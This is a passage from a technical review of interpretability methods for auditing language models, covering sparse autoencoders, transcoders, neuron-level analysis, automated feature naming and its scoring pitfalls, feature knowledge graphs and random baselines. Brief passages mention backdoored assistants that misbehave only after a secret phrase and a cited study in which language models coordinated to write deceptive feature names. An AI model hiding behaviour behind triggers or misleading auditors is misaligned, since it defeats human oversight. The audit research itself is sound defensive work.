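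This approach takes a lot of computation and reading time. Activations in the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters have 4,096 numbers, so each feature needs 4,096 weights in the encoder and another 4,096 in the decoder. The Qwen team's dictionaries for this model have about 65,000 features per layer. That takes over 500 million weights for one layer and about 19 billion for all 36, more than twice as many as the model itself has.

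Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature number 6,159 at one layer is unrelated to feature number 6,159 at the next. An auditor who can examine only one layer may miss concepts that are clearer at others. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of at least two sizes for every layer, with the widest range of sizes at four layers between 25% and 85% of the way through each model. At each layer, they trained separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than replacing either of the other two.

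A dictionary cannot include a feature for a concept that never comes up in its training text. This matters when an audit concerns behaviour that a model learned late in its training. Most of the Qwen dictionaries describe base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Only the dictionaries for the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters come from an assistant version. McDougall and colleagues adapted all their dictionaries to the assistant versions by training the dictionaries further on chats, with user prompts from two public collections and answers written by the Gemma models. Even so, if an assistant behaves badly only after a secret phrase, chats that never include the phrase would not reveal that behaviour.

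### The scale of current dictionaries

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of the kind of concept the method can locate. Outsiders could not repeat the work because they had no access to the model's activations.

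The newest large collections are narrower but cover whole models, and anyone can download them. Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and its largest dictionaries have about a million features. According to Endigest, which summarises technical blogs automatically, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to make it. Qwen-Scope has 14 groups of dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. For these, the Qwen team also trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as an activation has numbers, compared with 16 times for ordinary models.

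Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, also lists collections for the open models Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It lists Llama Scope R1 too, which covers an open Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the method's early backers have become less interested in improving it. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has given lower priority to basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has deprecated its public tool for steering Llama 3 with features, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Existing dictionaries may still be useful for audits despite these decisions, and McDougall and colleagues suggest using theirs to look for hidden goals.

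### Following a concept across layers

A concept that persists through ten layers may appear as ten features, one in each layer's dictionary. It may also be spread so thinly over several layers that no single dictionary shows it clearly. A crosscoder addresses both problems by learning one dictionary for several layers. In the version that McDougall and colleagues trained, each feature's encoder takes its input from one layer, and its decoder helps rebuild the activations of that layer and any later ones in the set. Information from later layers therefore can't affect the reading of an earlier one.

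Other methods describe the model's computation as well as its contents. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from that part's input instead of rebuilding the input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on Qwen3 models. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature also helps predict the feed-forward outputs of every later layer. When researchers hold the model's attention fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another becomes a weighted sum, so they can trace how the model reached an answer.

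Following features across layers takes a lot of computation. A set of ordinary transcoders for a 30-layer model needs 30 decoders, whereas a cross-layer version needs one from each layer to itself and to every later layer, or 465 in total. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models and limited crosscoders to four layers per model. To save time, they started the crosscoders from features of the single-layer dictionaries, leaving out features that repeated an earlier layer's concept. The directions stayed fairly close to these starting points throughout training. This suggests that the single-layer features were already good approximations, although the directions may not have moved far enough to find better ones.

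*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive way to connect neighbouring layers. An encoder reduces one layer's activation to a few features, and a decoder predicts the next layer's activation from them. Running the prediction through the rest of the unchanged model shows which next token the features lead to.

*Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, an article by Garg, Yu and Sajjad published by the Canadian research institute Mila, describes CLVQ-VAE, a method that represents each activation with a single dictionary entry instead of a mixture. It replaces an activation from a lower layer with one entry and learns to predict a higher layer's activation from that entry. Words such as "great", "awesome" and "superb" lead to similar activations in the higher layer, so they can share an entry for praise. A sparse autoencoder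 might split them among several features, which a researcher would then have to group by hand.

Garg and colleagues tested CLVQ-VAE on four models that classified texts by sentiment, toxicity or news topic. Removing one concept lowered a model's accuracy by up to 93%. People who saw only a word cloud of the concept guessed the model's decision correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from an older clustering method. The concepts also helped explain mistakes. One review praised an actor's impersonations, but the model classed it as negative because the decision rested on a concept of imitation that included "parody" and "fake".

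These tasks suit the method because a classifier's decision often depends on one idea. The sentence about the hospital's accountants would be harder because it would need an entry for the combination of medicine and accounting, or the description would lose one of the two. With a separate entry for each combination, the dictionary would have to be very large to describe open conversation.

### The case for going back to neurons

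In October and November 2026, several researchers took up the argument for using neurons that Arora and colleagues had made in January. If auditors can read a model's neurons directly, the neurons serve as the inventory. Auditors then don't need to train a second network, which might introduce units that aren't in the model.

Neurons in most current models differ slightly from the simple kind. Each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, shrinks the first to near zero if it is negative, and multiplies the two together. The product can be positive or negative, so the neuron either adds its fixed pattern to the residual stream or subtracts it. Different texts produce the two signs, so researchers treat each neuron as two units, called poles.

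*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, lists three reasons why researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons: a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread across many neurons.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, disputes the first reason. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata put the share of poles with a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also respond to a few minor variations on it. A further 7% or so combine two jobs that are related, and Cammarata can't yet explain the other 2 to 4%. Many apparent mixtures had developed from one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata blames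 the messy neurons of an early image model, InceptionV1, on flaws in its design. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

The 90% figure is an informal estimate and depends on what counts as one job. Someone who saw "iy" and "do it yourself" without the step connecting them would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% for GPT-2, which came from a different model and a stricter test. Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on how many weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

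Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They published an atlas of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Descriptions written by AI agents distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison.

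Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and scripture, even though its output has one clear meaning. An automated description based on its inputs doesn't mention John. An inventory of neurons therefore needs to record both the inputs and the outputs of each neuron.

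The evidence on the other two reasons is thinner. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. On facts, they partly agree with the old objection. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. An auditor could read such neurons, but would find no single entry for a fact such as a charity's number of staff.

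Superposition can also persist when every neuron responds to a single concept. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which all add their patterns to the same list of 4,096 numbers, so the patterns have to overlap. The forum post on polysemanticity defines superposition in this broader sense, as having more features than the activations have dimensions.

### Are learned features mostly neurons?

Dictionaries and neurons partly describe the same things, which matters to an auditor deciding whether to use both. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the models they came from. Many features were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model tested and 37.1% in the largest.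 They accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activity because they fired far more often than other features. Copies were much rarer in early layers.

The copies also seem to account for most of the features' effect. In a Llama model, a group of features that are mostly copies of neurons handles addition, and removing the copies' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

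In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a feed-forward layer with only its most active neurons and a small learned correction. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with transcoders did, although the transcoders matched the layer's numerical output more closely. They infer that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they had trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, which may explain some of the neurons' advantage.

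Learned features still do better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then checked what made each fire most strongly. The feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons in ordinary models almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model, which has many more neurons, neurons succeeded for 20.1% of phrases. Gemma 3 had no neuron for "red" but activated three neurons with mixed meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into a feature for the colour alone. An auditor looking for one chemical or product name might therefore need a dictionary, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such features.

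### How much of the model the neuron results cover

Nearly all the favourable results concern strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature. When they sampled from its full range, the neuron was noticeably harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues answer that weak activations hardly matter because the model works almost as well without them, but they averaged its performance over many texts. A behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million has almost no effect on that average, so the test can't show whether weak activations matter for that behaviour.

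The model they chose may also have flattered the result. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they needed on each token went up:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
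| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues studied a model in which one expert processes every token, and they left that expert's neurons untouched. Counting those neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original test. An auditor can still read one neuron at a time, but a complete account of a single token would involve tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. A sparse dictionary gives a far shorter account. The smaller Qwen setting has 50 active features at each of 36 layers, or 1,800 per token, though without the same limit on the rise in loss.

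The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around its safety training. An auditor most needs the inventory to work in these conditions.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image model AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on the main directions in which the model's activations vary. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's explanation that early designs produced messy neurons may apply to it too. The result is therefore weak evidence against using neurons to explain current language models.

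The new work makes neurons a reasonable place for an auditor to start, especially in the later layers. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The evidence doesn't yet support using neurons as a complete inventory.

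### Models built around named concepts

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, avoids the search for concepts by building them into the model. The company describes its model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling has 8 billion parameters and learned by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Between its last layer and the matrix that scores the vocabulary, Guide Labs inserted a module that expresses each activation as a sum:

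h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Steerling has about 33,000 known concepts. To obtain them, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged the tags into a standard list, and trained a model that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. During training, Steerling had to predict these labels as well as the masked tokens. It also learned about 100,000 concepts without labels. The residual holds whatever neither set of concepts captures.

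Each vocabulary score is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the residual. If the word "scalpel" scores 5.0, for example, 3.1 might come from a known concept for surgery, 1.2 from discovered concepts and 0.7 from the residual. Setting the surgery concept to zero would then lower the score by exactly 3.1. With a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction is only approximate, and later layers transform it further.

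Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking at the words the concept makes most likely. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken characters and the word "you" in six languages. On the company's own measure of coherence, most known concepts score around 0.35 to 0.45 and most discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30, but a language model given the top words and labels rated both kinds about equally clear.

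According to Guide Labs, the constraint adds few parameters and does little harm to performance. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling was trained on a total of 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also reports that the share of a prediction that passes through concepts, rather than the residual, grows with the computing power used in training.

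The exact split covers only the final step. It shows that surgery contributed 3.1 to "scalpel", but not how the earlier layers computed the score for surgery. Those layers form an ordinary transformer, so an auditor would need the other methods to study them. The labels also describe topics in documents. They may include surgery and SQL, but there is no reason to expect them to include a goal that the model acquires during training. Such a goal would have to appear among the discovered concepts or in the residual. The approach also does not help with a model already trained in the usual way.

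### Cost, labels and reach

| Approach | Cost | Labels needed to build it | Concepts it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for chosen concepts | Under a minute per concept on one graphics processor | Hundreds of prompts or more per concept | Only those on the auditor's list |
| Sparse autoencoders | A large extra network for every layer | None | Those that recur in the training text and help to rebuild activations |
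| Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders | Higher, and rising steeply with the number of layers | None | Also those that span several layers |
| The model's own neurons | No training | None | Those with a neuron of their own, which leaves out many narrow ones |
| Concepts built in from the start | Training a new model | Machine-made labels for over a trillion tokens | About 33,000 chosen in advance and 100,000 discovered |

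For an open model that already has a public dictionary, an auditor can combine the first, second and fourth approaches with little effort, using vectors for the concerns they can name and neurons and features for anything they did not think of. Interpreting the results then takes the most work. The vectors come with names, but the dictionaries for all 36 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model contain about 2.4 million features, each identified only by a number.

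## Naming the entries and linking them

Naming those 2.4 million features by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, so researchers have language models do it instead. The practice goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of GPT-2's neurons and scored them.

### From examples to a name

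Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and save the passages on which an entry is most active. They show some of these passages to a second language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common. Then they check the description against passages they didn't show the explainer.

Suppose a feature is most active on "she reached for her inhaler", "the attack left him wheezing" and "a clinic for asthmatic children". The explainer would probably call it "asthma". But the same passages would also fit a feature for breathing, illness or medical treatment, so the name is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

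*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how Transluce, an AI research lab, has the explainer write several descriptions of each neuron, scores how well each one predicts the neuron's activity, and keeps the best. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites evidence that giving the explainer extra context can make its descriptions vaguer.

These names describe only what activates an entry. To name an entry by its effect on the output, researchers multiply its direction by the model's final matrix and see which words' scores rise most. For the asthma feature, the words might be "inhaler", "lungs" and "breath". This method can correct a name that was based on inputs, as with the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found adding "John" to the output. It doesn't work for features that don't favour particular words, but an auditor can still steer with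 such a feature and read what the model writes.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method that turns a feature's direction into a description without collecting any passages. Researchers looking for hidden goals use related methods to turn whole activations into free text.

### Scoring a name

In simulation, the test OpenAI used in 2023, a language model reads the description and a text, and predicts how active the entry is on each token. The score is the correlation between the true activity a and the predicted activity s:

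r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are averages over all the tokens. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the predictions are 0, 0, 4 and 8, the correlation is 40/√(48 × 44), or about 0.87.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that only about 1,000 neurons in OpenAI's project, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. They add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the simulating model's skill at matching patterns. Simulation also favours broad descriptions. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a description so broad that the simulating model marks the word "stop" wherever it appears. The correlation can still be high even if the feature responds to "stop" only in some contexts.

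*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two simpler tests. In detection, a language model acts as a judge. It reads the description and a whole passage, and answers whether the entry is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the judge answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both tests can use balanced accuracy as the score:

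score = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

The score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Suppose the feature named "asthma" actually responds to anything about breathing, including snoring, diving and yoga, but responds most strongly to asthma. With ten active and ten inactive passages, the results might be:

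| Description | Active passages | Inactive passages | Active accepted | Inactive accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "asthma" | Strongest only | Random | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "asthma" | Full range | Random | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| "health" | Full range | Random | 7 | 0 | 0.85 |
| "health" | Full range | Other medical topics | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| "breathing" | Full range | Other medical topics | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |

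A test that uses only the strongest activations gives the narrow name a perfect score. If the test compares the feature's activations only with random text, "health" also scores well, although that name can't distinguish this feature from other medical features.

The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against both errors. Two language models write descriptions, and each judges the other's. To write a description, a model reads up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The test passages also come from all four quarters, and some of the inactive ones activate another feature with a similar direction.

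In input synthesis, a language model writes new passages from the description, and researchers measure how strongly they activate the entry. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to produce passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are complete. The name "asthma" is too narrow for the breathing feature but would still pass this test, because passages about asthma strongly activate the feature.

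Tigges and colleagues also ran a stricter form of simulation. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activity predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The figure applies only to strong activations, above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activity or below the 3rd.

### Scores that don't depend on the name

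A name can score high for reasons unrelated to the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 features. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that used only the number of marked tokens and the number expected in inactive passages scored 0.969, while the language models that read the description and the text scored 0.838.

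The judges don't seem to have relied on the number of marks. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while the score of a Llama model that had judged many of the stored tests hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. But if a rule that ignores the description can score 0.969, a score of 0.84 is by itself weak evidence that a description is good.

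A better check is to run the same test with the descriptions shuffled among the features. On passages without such clues, Chen found that one judge's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The difference shows that the judge was using the descriptions, although a correlation of 0.331 is low.

Feldhus and Kopf regard tests that intervene in the model as the most rigorous, because these tests check whether an entry affects the output as its description predicts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies such a test to GPT-4's early descriptions and reports that even those with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

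### How a plausible name goes wrong

*DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a small Gemma model that has an automated score of 0.93 but responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A single short description can hardly cover both. An auditor who trusted the score might read the neuron's activity in an ordinary conversation as a sign of mathematics.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates faults in a feature's name from faults in the feature itself. The name is at fault when the explainer misses a pattern in spelling or a shared topic or tone, and a better description would solve the problem. For example, if a feature responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", an explainer that attends only to meaning might call it "personal letters" instead of "typing errors".

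Rewriting a feature's description doesn't help if the passages that activate it have nothing in common. It also doesn't help when two features split a concept arbitrarily, for example when each responds to some mathematical terms but neither follows a pattern of its own. Each feature looks fine alone, but an auditor who watched only one would miss every case that activates the other.

To find such faults, Kim and colleagues compare descriptions from three explainers and scores from three tests. Agreement counts as evidence that a description is sound, though the explainers may share biases. People then label some features by hand, and a classifier extends their labels to the rest. In a trial, three experts used this approach on 16,384 features.

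Even an accurate name may fit many entries, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls descriptive collision. Neuronpedia has over 50 million entries that users can search by description. If 40 features of one model are described as "medical terms", a search finds all of them but doesn't show which one the model uses for dosages. And if the feature for dosages is named "numbers followed by units", the search for medical terms misses it.

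Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive names for features. This gives auditors a reason not to rely on the model under audit, or a close relative of it, to write or score the names.

### From a list to a graph

An accurate list of features still doesn't show how the features relate. A single sentence can activate thousands of them, including many for punctuation and common phrasing. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (April 2026), Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve of Stanford University proposed turning the list into a graph, with features as points and links between related ones. They built one from a biology textbook.

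They used the original Gemma Scope, an earlier set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 models, and took about 65,000 features from each of layers 20 and 21. They recorded which features were active on each sentence of the textbook *Concepts of Biology* and, for comparison, of *World History* and *Physical Geology*. A feature for commas or for phrases like "in this chapter" is active in all three books, while one for ribosomes is active mainly in the biology book.

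The first filter removed features that were rarely or weakly active on the biology book. It ranked the rest by how much more active they were on that book than on the other two, and by how concentrated their activity was in particular parts of it. The top 30,000 went on to the next stage.

For each of these features, the researchers compiled a file with its existing description, example sentences from the biology book and the comparison books, and the titles of the chapters where it was active. They dropped features that had no description or whose description covered only the form of words. An automated judge then checked whether the described concept was visible in the biology sentences, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it was distinctive. The names therefore influence which features enter the graph. For example, a feature for chromosomes could be dropped just because it was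 named "words beginning with chrom-".

#### Features that occur together

The first graph links features that are active in the same sentences. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. The strength of a link is the Jaccard score:

J(a, b) = n(a and b) / (n(a) + n(b) − n(a and b))

Here n is the number of sentences in which a given feature, or a given pair of features, is present. Suppose a feature for photosynthesis is present in 40 sentences, one for chlorophyll in 30, and both in 20. The score is 20 / (40 + 30 − 20), or 0.4, because 20 of the 50 sentences with either feature have both.

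The formula keeps very common features from dominating the graph. If a feature for cells is present in 500 sentences and also shares 20 of them with the chlorophyll feature, their link scores only 20/510, or about 0.04. Each feature keeps only its strongest links. The researchers built similar graphs for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, counting a feature as present if it appears in at least one sentence of the unit.

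#### Features that may influence others

The second graph covers one sentence at a time and has arrows from features at layer 20 to features at layer 21. The arrows pass through a transcoder with about 16,000 features, which approximates what happens between the two layers. For an arrow from feature a to feature b, each transcoder feature contributes at each token:

contribution = (match between a and what the transcoder feature reads) × (its strength) × (match between what it writes and b)

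The contribution is zero unless a and b are both active on that token, and negative matches also count as zero. For example, if the match on the way in is 0.5, the strength is 4 and the match on the way out is 0.3, the contribution is 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The weight of the arrow is the sum of these contributions over all tokens and transcoder features.

This calculation identifies possible routes of influence, but it doesn't establish that a caused b. The transcoder feature might have been active because of some third feature, and b might have been active already, since the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. The weight also doesn't reflect how strongly a is active, and it leaves out cases where one feature suppresses another. Winnicki and colleagues describe the arrows as a "middle ground" between correlation and a literal causal claim. An auditor could test an arrow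 by switching off a and checking whether b weakens.

The transcoder adds another uncertainty. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder features they studied, apart from the near-copies of neurons, were less stable between training runs than those near-copies and did not match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. An arrow that depends on such features may partly describe the transcoder instead of the model.

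#### Names for the links

Winnicki and colleagues then named the links in much the same way as features are named. For each pair of features that occur together, they collected sentences with both features and sentences with only one. An automated step first checked that the shared sentences supported both concepts, then proposed a short phrase for the relation. It rejected phrases that were generic, got the direction of the relation wrong or merely repeated the features' names.

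The sentences matter because a feature's description alone can be misleading. For example, a feature described as "yellow" had a link to one for national parks. Their shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link concerned the place name and had little to do with the colour. Arrows are named in a similar way, using the sentences in which they are strongest. The study gives examples of named links but no accuracy score for them, and Feldhus and Kopf consider automatically describing whole networks of interacting features an open problem.

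To make dense graphs readable, the researchers also grouped features into a tree and merged some groups into single points. The grouping depends on how similar the features' descriptions are, so a wrong description can put a feature in the wrong group. Group titles also need checking. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* notes that in the Transluce system, a group's title summarises the descriptions of its neurons, and nobody tests the title against their activity.

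### What the textbook's structure shows

Winnicki and colleagues tested the first graph by checking whether it matched the textbook's organisation. They assigned each feature to its main chapter and measured how much of the total link strength joined features from the same chapter:

| Graph built from | Share of link strength within chapters |
|---|---|
| Sentences | 87.0% |
| Paragraphs | 81.1% |
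| Subchapters | 57.5% |
| Chapters | 23.0% |

The sentence graph matches the book's chapters well. If the book had 20 equally represented chapters, random links would match about 5% of the time. The match also extends to subchapters. The four on the respiratory system activate overlapping parts of the graph, each with a different centre. The share of matching links probably falls for larger units of text because two features can count as occurring together even if they are many pages apart.

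Some of this match comes from the filter. The researchers didn't use chapter labels to arrange the graph, but the ranking favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, and the judge saw the chapter titles. A feature for energy, which matters in nearly every chapter of a biology book, would rank lower than one for the trachea. Removing features that appear across many chapters raises the share of links within chapters. A fairer test would choose the features with one biology textbook and build the graph from another.

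Even a perfect match could come mostly from the text. A sentence about the lungs often mentions the trachea, so features for the two will occur together in any model that can tell the words apart. A graph of the words themselves would probably recover many of the chapters, but the study doesn't include that comparison. If someone edited the book to say repeatedly that the heart filters urea from the blood, features for the heart and for urea would gain a strong link, whether or not the model had learned that the kidneys do this.

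The model's features are specific enough to distinguish the respiratory system from the endocrine system, and parts of the respiratory system from one another, which is evidence that the model represents these topics. The result doesn't show which facts the model has learned about them, because the textbook supplied the facts in every sentence the model read. To learn more about the model's own associations, researchers could build the graph from answers the model gives without the book, or compare the graph with one from a model trained on little biology.

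In their abstract, Winnicki and colleagues call their result a "global map of model knowledge" that makes it possible to audit whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Their evidence covers only one subject and two adjacent layers, which isn't enough to follow a chain of reasoning through the model. In the discussion, they don't claim to have shown that such graphs give a more faithful view of reasoning, and they leave comparing the graphs with written reasoning to later work. To do such an audit, researchers would need to trace an answer across many layers, compare the trace with the model's written explanation, and change the features involved to see whether the answer changes.

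For now, the graph is most useful as a search aid. An auditor who has found a feature for one toxin can follow its links to features for related toxins, laboratory methods or symptoms, and then test each directly.

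## Testing whether the map is correct and complete

An auditor who follows a link from one toxin to another needs to know whether to trust both entries. A high score for a feature's name shows only that a judge can use the name to predict when the feature is active. The feature might still be a by-product of the method that found it, it might fail to activate on texts where it should, or the model might not use it. Even if every entry is sound, the map may be missing one that matters to the audit.

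### Control labels and untrained networks

The easiest check is to run the same procedure on data where there is nothing to find. For a probe, this means a control task, in which the probe is trained on random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose a probe for dangerous chemicals scores 92% with the real labels and 90% when each word gets a random label, so its selectivity is only 2 points. Another probe that scores 88% with the real labels and 53% with random ones is less accurate, but its selectivity of 35 points is much better evidence that the activations encode danger.

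Repeated shuffling also shows how often luck alone would produce a result. If the auditor shuffles the labels 99 times and the real labels beat every shuffle, that is decent evidence for one vector, because meaningless labels would do this only one time in 100. In a map of 10,000 vectors, though, about 100 meaningless ones would pass, so a large map needs more shuffles or a second test on new texts.

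A dictionary is learned without labels, so Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of shuffling labels in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of several Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model name and score the features. The features scored about as well as those from the trained models, even though a model with random weights can't produce coherent text.

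This happens because every token still enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers preserve many of the differences between tokens. A feature can therefore respond only to the word "arsenic" even in a model that has learned nothing. The explainer names the feature "arsenic", the judge finds that the name fits, and the score is high. The name accurately describes the text but gives no information about what the model has learned.

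Heap and colleagues did find that features from random models tended to respond to particular tokens, while trained models also had more abstract features that responded to many different tokens with a shared meaning. So if an auditor finds a feature that is active on "arsenic", on "nerve agent" and on a description of a poisoning that names no substance, the feature is unlikely to come from token identity alone.

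Random baselines can also test a map with named entries. Jiangang Chen (2026), in *LINGTAI*, built 161 entries for programming concepts without any training. For each concept, a coding model read the concept's title, and the activation at the last token became the entry. While the model solved 50 programming problems, Chen measured how similar each activation was to each of the 161 entries, then took the variance of those similarities. The test was whether this one number could pick out the tokens where the model was most uncertain about what to write next. The scores give the chance that an uncertain token ranks above another token, so guessing gives 0.5:

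| What the variance is taken over | Score |
|---|---|
| The raw activation, without any entries | 0.736 |
| 161 named concepts | 0.722 |
| 161 clusters of activations | 0.630 |
| The 20 main directions of variation | 0.573 |
| 161 random entries | 0.499 |

The named concepts predicted the model's uncertainty clearly better than the random ones, so the result doesn't hold for just any set of 161 vectors. But the raw activation did slightly better than the named concepts, so the names make the signal easier to read without making it more predictive. A harder control would build the entries in the same way from an unrelated subject, such as cookery. If "simmer" and "whisk" predicted a coding model's uncertainty equally well, the prediction would not depend on the concepts being about programming.

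Chen also found that a representation can divide activations sharply even when the division isn't related to anything outside the representation. Some of the main directions of variation separated high-activity from low-activity tokens by a factor of up to 70.7, but were almost unrelated to the model's uncertainty or negatively related to it. An auditor who sees two clear clusters in a map still needs an independent measurement to show that they mean something.

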